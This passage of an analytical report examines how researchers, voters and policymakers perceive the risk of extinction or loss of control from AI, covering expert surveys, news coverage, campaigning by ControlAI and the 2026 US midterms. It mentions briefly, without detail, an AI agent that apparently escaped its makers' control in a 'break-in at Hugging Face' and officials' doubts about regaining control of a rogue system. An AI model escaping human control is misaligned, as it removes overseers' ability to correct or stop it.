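These estimates are further apart than they look, because they cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, a total risk of *p* over *n* years would imply a yearly risk of

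1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years comes to about 33% a year. Williams's estimate was for a world without regulation, which may explain part of the gap. But two people who work on the same technology at rival companies could hardly disagree this much if either had a reliable way to calculate the risk.

Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, with current and former employees of the leading companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that number absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that many of the interviewees work on safety,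 and that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

The heads of the companies joined in on September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was too little. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation, and that each could simply stop.

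### Three surveys of experts

Learning what researchers in general think requires asking many of them the same question. Three recent projects did this, but their questions differed greatly from one project to the next.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of researchers in more than 90 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel run by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT. The third study is the latest survey by AI Impacts, the group Grace leads. It was published in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results in detail.

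| | University College London | Queensland and MIT | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "What worries you most about AI?", answered in the respondent's own words | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? |
| Answers | 3,718 | 272 | 1,489 |
| Response rate | Not given by Karanam | A panel recruited for the study | About 10% |
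| Date | Published in autumn 2025 | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks | Median 10%, mean 18% |

No single worry dominated the AI researchers' answers. Malicious use, the most common, appeared in 10.6% of them, misinformation in 8.8% and bias in 4.5%. Karanam concludes from the few mentions of existential risk that AI researchers are not very concerned about extinction, but the same reasoning would imply that more than 90% of them are not worried about misinformation. The category for existential risk is also narrow. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned the disempowerment of humans. The three categories together make up at most 8.4% of answers, and probably a little less, because one answer could count under several.

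The Queensland and MIT researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their ratings over several rounds. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the highest probabilities as 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% for concentration of power. Even assuming that developers and governments took practical precautions, the experts put five of the 24 risks above 10%, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that all 24 stayed above 5%.

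These numbers are less frightening than they sound because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a week might qualify without bringing humanity closer to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a separate group of experts in May and June 2026. They gave a median probability of 62% that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 70%. These forecasts predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so they are fairly good evidence that experts expected serious harm before they had seen much of it.

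Of the three, only AI Impacts asked for the probability of the worst outcome. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2023, and got 2,052 replies. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the average but hardly affect the middle answer.

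*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median has since doubled, but researchers' concern about extinction probably rose by much less. People asked for a small probability tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when fairly few of them change their minds. The mean for the same question, which Kestin and Soares note was 16.2% in 2023, rose only to 18.3%.

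Nine in ten of the researchers emailed did not reply. The true share who would give a probability of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey can't rule them out without information about the people who didn't reply. The authors think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Judging by September's warnings, including more of them might have raised the result.

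### Why both headlines can be right

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently end human control of the world, probably after she has retired, while seeing fabricated videos of politicians every day. She could answer "fake news" when University College London asks what worries her most and "10%" when AI Impacts asks for a probability. A reporter could use the first answer in a story about experts who dismiss doomsday and the second in a story about experts who fear it.

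In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. A journalist could use these results to report either that researchers worry more about misinformation than about AI escaping control, or that close to half of them are seriously concerned about AI escaping control.

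Surveys that ask researchers what to do also produce mixed results. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Someone can reasonably fear a technology and still want it soon, for instance because she expects it to cure diseases.

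There is less evidence about whether researchers have changed their minds since the summer of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them online on October 1–9. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result is compatible with no change since 2024.

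### Voters rate the risks higher than experts do

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) found in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* that the public was more worried than experts about advanced AI. If concern simply passed from experts to the public and weakened on the way, the public would be less worried. In October 2023 they asked 118 AI researchers and 396 registered US voters about 18 possible harms from advanced AI "in the next decade or two", ranging from lost privacy to extinction. Respondents used sliders to rate each harm's likelihood from 0 to 100% and the damage it would do from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

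Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely, and they differed most from experts in how much harm they expected from terrorists using AI. But both groups saw the collapse of civilization and similar outcomes as much less likely than economic disruption or lost privacy, and much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and voters were more eager than experts to slow development.

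The gap may have causes other than expertise. The experts came from all over the world and had an average age of 32, and 99 of the 118 were men. The voters were Americans with an average age of 44, and about half were women. In studies of other hazards, women often rate the risks higher than men do, so the gap might be smaller between experts and voters of the same sex and age. All respondents also read an introduction saying that advanced AI was expected to transform society as it outperformed humans at more and more tasks. That may have influenced voters more than experts, who already had their own views.

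The way Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited experts could have hidden part of the gap instead. They emailed 8,000 people, offered $50 for ten minutes, and heard from 1.5%. The subject line mentioned risks from AI, which may have attracted researchers who were already worried. The voters saw an advertisement for a survey about "societal issues". Weighting the voters' answers to match the electorate also made that sample less precise than its size suggests. After that adjustment, 396 people provide about as much information as

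396 / 2.8 ≈ 141

people drawn at random, which means a margin of error of about 8 points on any percentage.

Later surveys also suggest that the public is warier of AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, whereas the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were evenly split between preferring faster and slower progress.

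The public worries more about AI than experts do, even though it generally expects slower progress. It expected less progress than experts did on 71% of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. People seem to expect more harm than experts do from a weaker technology. Slovic found a similar split between experts and the public over nuclear power, so experts' warnings about AI may be strengthening a fear that many people would have had anyway.

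### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners have long hoped to persuade people by telling them that nearly all climate scientists agree. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments that tested messages about scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimate of how much scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. It changed their own belief in the facts by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

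Such a message would be harder to write for advanced AI, because researchers agree much less. A campaigner could truthfully say that half of the researchers in one survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, and an opponent could reply that 3% in another named existential risk as what worried them most. An experiment could test how much a reporter's choice between these statistics matters by showing each one to a random half of its participants and then asking how likely they think extinction is. If the climate results are a guide, that choice would change people's beliefs about experts much more than their beliefs about AI.

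### Are the warnings advertising?

Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell AI, which makes people suspicious. In 2023 critics argued that talk of extinction was good publicity because it made the companies' products seem very powerful. Others suspected that the companies wanted rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

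The July 2026 letter gives this suspicion some support. Axios reports that Altman told journalists OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A letter from employees is less impressive as a protest if an employer helped draft it and then endorsed it, and the request required no sacrifice from the companies. The companies may also have an interest in a coordinated slowdown, which would let the leaders keep their lead while spending less. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was asked about marketing and encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

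But many of the people giving the warning have nothing to sell. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his wealth. OpenAI later let departing employees keep their shares. Coxon gave up his job and anticipated the objection by writing "This is not a marketing stunt". He also claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

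Karanam's data allow a rough test of whether commercial interest caused the talk of extinction. If it did, researchers in industry should bring up extinction more often than those at universities. About the same share of each group did. This is decent evidence about ordinary researchers, who gain little from what they write in a survey, but it doesn't show what motivates executives when they speak to reporters or to Congress.

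Researchers could learn more about the executives' motives by comparing what they say in public with what they say in private. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to publish internal emails. If those showed that executives privately thought extinction was a fantasy, the advertising theory would look strong. Altman's record is some evidence against it, because he wrote early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Researchers could also check whether companies warn more often just before they raise money, and whether warnings bring in customers.

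The companies' actions on regulation are harder to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. This is hard to reconcile with either a desire for safety rules that keep out smaller rivals or a sincere fear of extinction, although OpenAI said it preferred a federal law.

Both theories fit the fact that no company has stopped on its own. If every company would rather they all slowed down than none did, but would also rather race than be the only one to stop, each will keep going while sincerely asking for a general slowdown. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline. Irving thinks the dilemma is largely an excuse. Finding out would require seeing what a company does when its rivals make a credible offer to stop.

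Executives' warnings about AI can be true even when they are given for selfish reasons. Their self-interest is a good reason to give what they say little weight and to look at what people without a stake think. Those people disagree about the risk of extinction, but the typical researcher who answered the AI Impacts survey did not consider it negligible. Publicity may well explain when and how executives talk about extinction, but it can't explain why academics and people who have resigned say the same thing.

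### What the news has covered

Researchers study news coverage through content analysis. They collect a set of articles, define categories such as "mentions loss of control", and have people or software assign each article to them. Two people should code the same articles independently, because high agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose each of two coders marks 10% of articles as mentioning extinction, and they agree on 90% of all articles. If they marked articles at random, they would already agree on

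0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

of them. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, counts only the improvement over chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

which most researchers would consider mediocre. The same problem affects open-ended surveys. Karanam was the main coder of the University College London answers, and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

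Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published the best-known early study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017. They paid online workers to label paragraphs about AI in *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 as optimistic or pessimistic, and to note particular hopes and fears. Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI became more common in the last few years of the period, so they were appearing in a leading newspaper well before ChatGPT. However, the study covers only one newspaper, and despite its title, it measures what reporters wrote, which is a poor substitute for public opinion.

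Ryazanov and colleagues (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analyzed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used software to label sentences by the kind of situation described, such as danger or someone making a statement. Coverage of AI rose about tenfold after the release. Articles increasingly centered on what experts and political leaders said, and linked AI more closely with danger. Such software can process far more text than people can, but it may miss irony, or count an article that ridicules a warning as one about danger. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins analyzed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by hand. Impending danger was also a major theme in these headlines, along with practical advice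 on using the technology.

These studies end before the summer of 2026, and careful content analyses usually take a year or more to appear. Individual stories from September do show how news reporting can change a warning. Hubinger gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top attributes the figure to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and shortens the period to "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

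Survey results lose detail in the same way when the news media report them. In January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to a critical article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 5% was the median answer from people who disagreed widely, and the question covered a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have made the survey series look less rigorous than it is, but accepts that terse descriptions of its methods may have contributed. By autumn 2026, readers could find "10%" attached to Hubinger's estimate of extinction within ten years, to AI Impacts' median for extinction or lost power at any time, and to the Delphi panel's threshold for a catastrophe by 2030 that might cause only financial losses.

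### Testing whether coverage moves opinion

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw carried out the classic test of agenda-setting during the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and counted how often local and national news covered each one. The two rankings were almost identical. This doesn't show that news coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors may cover what their readers already care about, and editors and readers may both react to the same events.

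Later researchers dealt with part of this problem by comparing news coverage and public concern over time. For AI, this would mean counting AI stories each week and asking a new sample of people each week to name the country's most important problems. If a burst of coverage in one week predicts more mentions of AI in the next, even after allowing for how often people mentioned it before, coverage probably led public concern. If mentions of AI predict later coverage, editors were following the public. The comparison can still mislead when one event affects both. For example, reporters may hear of a break-in on Monday, and the break-in itself may worry people by Friday.

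Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White measured how news stories affect public discussion in an experiment published in *Science* in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small news outlets. Groups of a few outlets agreed to publish stories on the same policy subject in one of two weeks, and the researchers chose the week at random, so outside events could not explain the results. Over the week, the stories increased social media posts on the subject by about 63% of a normal day's volume. The same design would work for stories on loss of control over AI, though it measures how much people talk about a subject, not how worried they are.

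Existing figures allow only a crude check of agenda-setting. The order of events in 2023 was consistent with it, since coverage rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release and the jump in Pew's measure of concern followed. The 2026 results were less clear. By June most Americans had noticed more coverage of AI, but even in September hardly any named technology to Gallup as the country's most important problem. Coverage may need to displace the cost of living as a concern before AI can appear in that ranking, which would be difficult.

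### Searches and films

Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to late 2025, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about chatbots and teenage suicide.

Search data of this kind usually come from Google Trends, which doesn't publish the number of searches. It sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. If "AI extinction" is on the same chart as a far more popular term, searches for it can double or triple and still look like zero. Campaigners also use the phrase, but somebody frightened by a headline is more likely to type "will AI kill us" or the name of the scientist in the story. The low figures are good evidence that the letters didn't lead large numbers of people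 to search for that phrase, but weaker evidence that people weren't interested.

The Seismic data end before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Other measures suggest that far more people were paying attention by September, when most Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. Coxon's post had 24.1 million views, but X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen and can count the same person more than once. About 119,000 people liked it, roughly one for every 200 views. These figures indicate how many people came across the warning, but a rise in searches during the same weeks would be better evidence that it made them curious, provided the comparison included searches for everyday phrases.

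Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave many people a picture of an AI takeover long before any of these warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues think this helps people imagine the danger but also makes it seem like entertainment, with killer robots and heroes who win in the end. The first effect appeared in Engagious' focus groups, where several participants who were horrified by the break-in compared it to films they had seen.

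## Policymakers: what they know, and whether public concern reaches them

Legislators and officials see the same headlines and films as everyone else, but lobbyists, advisers and campaigners also compete to influence what they think about AI. Researchers know much less about policymakers' views than about the public's, because policymakers are hard to reach and have little reason to fill in a survey. The evidence comes from a few studies, one campaign group's account of its own meetings, the November 2026 elections and the dates of AI laws.

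### Asking officials directly

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews, held from late 2019 through 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what kept governments from doing better.

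Most interviewees doubted that existing policies were adequate. Several thought governments improve their defenses only after a sizable disaster. A UN official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Someone who had written AI policy wasn't sure what would happen in a large international crisis involving AI.

These officials agree with the political scientists who think shocks open policy windows. But Covid arrived partway through the interviews, which would have made the interviewees think more about disasters. Nathan and Hyams also found their interviewees through trusted contacts, who then suggested others, so the study can't show how common these views are. If they are common, they could be partly self-fulfilling, since an official who believes nothing will pass before a disaster has little reason to propose anything.

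Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, used a larger sample and can show change over time. They put the same questions to 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Local officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
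| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on that rise is about 6 points for samples of this size. The officials changed their minds at about the same time as the public, whose concern rose by 14 points in Pew's surveys. The officials may have been responding to voters, or both groups may have been reacting to the same news. Either way, officials can change their views within a year without a disaster.

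Across the two surveys, most policymakers expected familiar harms from AI, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. They were less sure about larger dangers. When asked how AI would affect international conflict, 26% answered "don't know", and 24% gave that answer about the chance of a war between great powers. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their job, and 52% did not. Most also thought they probably wouldn't have to make such decisions in the next few years.

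Local officials don't regulate the most capable AI models, though their rules sometimes influence state law. National security officials are closer to decisions about those models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 of them, taken between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Nearly half had worked for the Department of Defense, a third for the White House and its offices, and 17% for Congress.

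The survey reported in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and closed just before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The answers therefore show what experienced officials thought before any AI agent was publicly known to have escaped its makers' control.

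Many respondents were already worried. The median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way for people to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Of the 42 people who answered the questions on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI system, and about a quarter were not confident or thought regaining control might be impossible.

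The security officials still seem less alarmed than AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, about half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a worse outcome, human extinction or a comparable loss of power, although that question had no time frame. Like the public, the officials worried most about people misusing AI, and 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States.

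The most widely quoted result is that 61% thought the risk of a catastrophe was too high. Respondents were asked how likely an AI catastrophe was, and how high a risk they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate equal to or higher than the risk they would accept. The figure leaves out anyone who skipped either question, perhaps because they had no estimate or didn't want to say how many deaths would be acceptable. It also includes people who gave the same number twice, such as 1% for both, and there could be many of them because people like round numbers.

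Almost all the respondents (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey can't show what others in national security think. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project. Even if the 111 respondents were a random sample, the finding that a third expected a loss of control would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

Some of the publicity overstated the results. According to Mauro, one of the survey's authors said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only a third of them expected this. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says that 93% of the cybersecurity group favored mandatory regulation. In the survey's breakdown, 26% of that group wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, 31% wanted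 standards for each sector, and 36% wanted a mixture.

The written comments may be more informative than the percentages. Respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation", so it depended on companies to explain what their own products could do.

### What lawmakers hear for the first time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, asks lawmakers for meetings and tells them that AI could cause human extinction. Its staff have probably discussed this risk with more legislators than anyone else has, and almost everything known about those conversations comes from the staff themselves.

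*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings that García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. The meetings were split about evenly between members of the House of Commons, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech. One member of staff told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

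Some policymakers were surprised, even uncomfortable, to learn that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. One thought a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others suspected the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez attributes policymakers' limited knowledge more to a lack of time than a lack of interest. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office can spend a week reading about AI.

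Andrea (2026), who also works for ControlAI, writes that the group often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence, but doesn't give a number. ControlAI has an interest in finding lawmakers uninformed, since its case for funding depends on the need to inform them. Its staff could easily find out how many are unaware of the risks by asking each lawmaker, before saying anything else, what could go wrong with AI. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the public the same open-ended test.

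By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. By May 5, 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the other three legislatures.

That statement is milder than most descriptions of it. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the British government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. A lawmaker who thinks extinction unlikely could sign it honestly. The 125 signatures therefore show that these lawmakers have heard of the risk and are willing to be publicly associated with warnings about it, which is a real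 step for a politician. They don't show how many of the signers believe that AI could end humanity.

### Whether the briefings changed anything

An evaluation co-written by lgonza compares ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. It is only loosely independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The authors disclose both facts and ask for criticism.

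They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any campaign they looked at, with only about three people working on it full time. Their figures for five of the campaigns imply these rates:

| Campaign | Who signed | Time | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on leaving the EU | 87 members of the Commons | 12 months | 7.3 |
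| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 members of the Commons | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | About 50 members of the Commons | 3 years | 1.4 |

The comparison overstates ControlAI's success in one respect, because it counts members of the Lords and the smaller legislatures, who are less powerful. About half of its 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs. It gained roughly three MPs a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge was asking for something that 61% of the public already wanted, while hardly any politician had spoken about extinction from AI when ControlAI began. The Big Ask had well over a hundred staff behind it, and its supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which takes a minute. It also got the law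 it campaigned for, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

García Martínez put the share of lawmakers who backed the campaign after a briefing at one in three, and lgonza puts it at about 48.5%. The later figure leaves out people who already supported the campaign before the meeting. With 160 meetings, that rate would produce about

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures,

so the remaining 47 or so apparently came from lawmakers who signed by email or before the briefing started. The number would be smaller if ControlAI held many more than 160 meetings, or if several lawmakers attended some of them. Still, it looks as though a good part of the support came from people who didn't need much persuading.

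None of these numbers shows what would have happened without ControlAI. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than those who ignore one, and AI was constantly in the news during those sixteen months. The group could have measured its own effect by writing to a randomly chosen half of the Commons first, then comparing how often members of each half mentioned loss of control in debates and written questions. It is too late to do this in Britain, where the group has already approached everyone, but the group could still do it in countries where it has just started.

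ControlAI's influence is clearest in the parliamentary record. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 the Labour politician Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped write the amendment, and eleven members from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. In Canada, where ControlAI has one employee, a parliamentary committee held hearings on superintelligence, and several witnesses came from ControlAI and its allies.

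Probably no member of parliament would have written that amendment without ControlAI. But a debate in the Lords is not binding, and amendments from outside the government rarely become law. ControlAI has shown that a small group can make legislators aware of the risk and get some of them to speak about it.

### Who else gets a meeting

In Britain ministers decide most policy, and they mostly hear from companies. lgonza uses official disclosures to count 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet the firms that build AI, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology firms regularly lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that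 it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

The pattern is similar in Brussels. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a French AI safety think tank, cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry attended 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one.

Emails from voters seem to have little effect on their own. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that these brought in between five and ten supporters, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. Polls may have more influence. García Martínez took YouGov results to her meetings with lawmakers and found that they generally received them well. In one poll, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that AI systems were safe before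 releasing them.

Some ministers knew about the risk without help from campaigners. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". More than a year later, the campaign group ControlAI was still asking his government to introduce the binding rules it had promised. So ignorance can't fully explain slow progress, at least in Britain.

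*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* disagrees, arguing that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that this is the main reason they aren't worried. The estimate comes from the author's own meetings, where perhaps a third of the policymakers at international forums didn't know that serious people saw a big problem. The essay warns readers to discount this because the author runs an organization that briefs policymakers on the risk.

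It also reports some counts that don't depend on the author's memory. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay says that the number doubled about every 5.5 months, but this can't be true of the whole period. Forty months at that rate would multiply the number by

2^(40 / 5.5) ≈ 155,

and even a single member in early 2023 would have become 155. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 13 months. Forty members is about 7% of Congress, and speaking about a risk is a low bar. The author counts only about three who push for safety even when it costs them something, such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who proposed compulsory tests for loss of control while his own party's administration was moving the other way.

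The essay's figures for a United Nations consultation on AI show that word searches can miss concern about loss of control. Organizations sent 1,534 written comments. A search for exact words found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader who looked for the idea instead of the word found concerns about loss of control in about 7% of the comments, or roughly 107. Counting words in speeches or bills will miss concern in the same way, since a senator can worry about machines that "we can't turn off" without saying "loss of control".

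### The midterm elections

Elections are supposed to be the main way public concern reaches policymakers, and AI was an issue in the US midterms of November 3, 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. In CNN's results, 23% reportedly called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote.

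We can learn very little from these numbers about public concern over advanced AI risk, because the question combines AI with data centers. One voter might tick "major factor" in the exit poll because she has heard that a proposed data center near her home will raise her electricity bill. Another might tick it because he has read about the break-in at Hugging Face and fears that AI will escape human control, a third because she expects AI to take her job, and a fourth because he likes the tax revenue from data centers. All four give the same answer, so the pollster can't separate their reasons.

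People's known objections suggest that Denise is the more typical voter. According to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complain that data centers are noisy, lower property values, use too much energy and water, and raise utility bills. Opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer. Reason's opinion piece *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes electricity prices as voters' main worry. All of these complaints are about ordinary, visible harms that any large factory might cause.

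Opposition to data centers has some connection with views of AI itself. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But the influence could run either way, since someone who is angry about a data center may come to dislike AI. Disliking AI in general is also very different from believing that it could escape control. Pollsters could have learned much more by asking half of the voters about data centers and the other half about "the risk that AI systems escape human control".

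The question format also raised the numbers, because voters rated each issue separately and could call all of them major. Reason notes that when NBC News asked in October for the single most important issue, 3% chose AI data centers. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports another survey of voters, in which about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The same gap between concern and priority appears in answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem.

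The strongest evidence of public feeling comes from local votes, where people had to make a decision. Opponents of data centers won 39 of 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. Candidates had a harder time using the issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns, but Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the issue, in which case the advertising didn't cause their weaker results.

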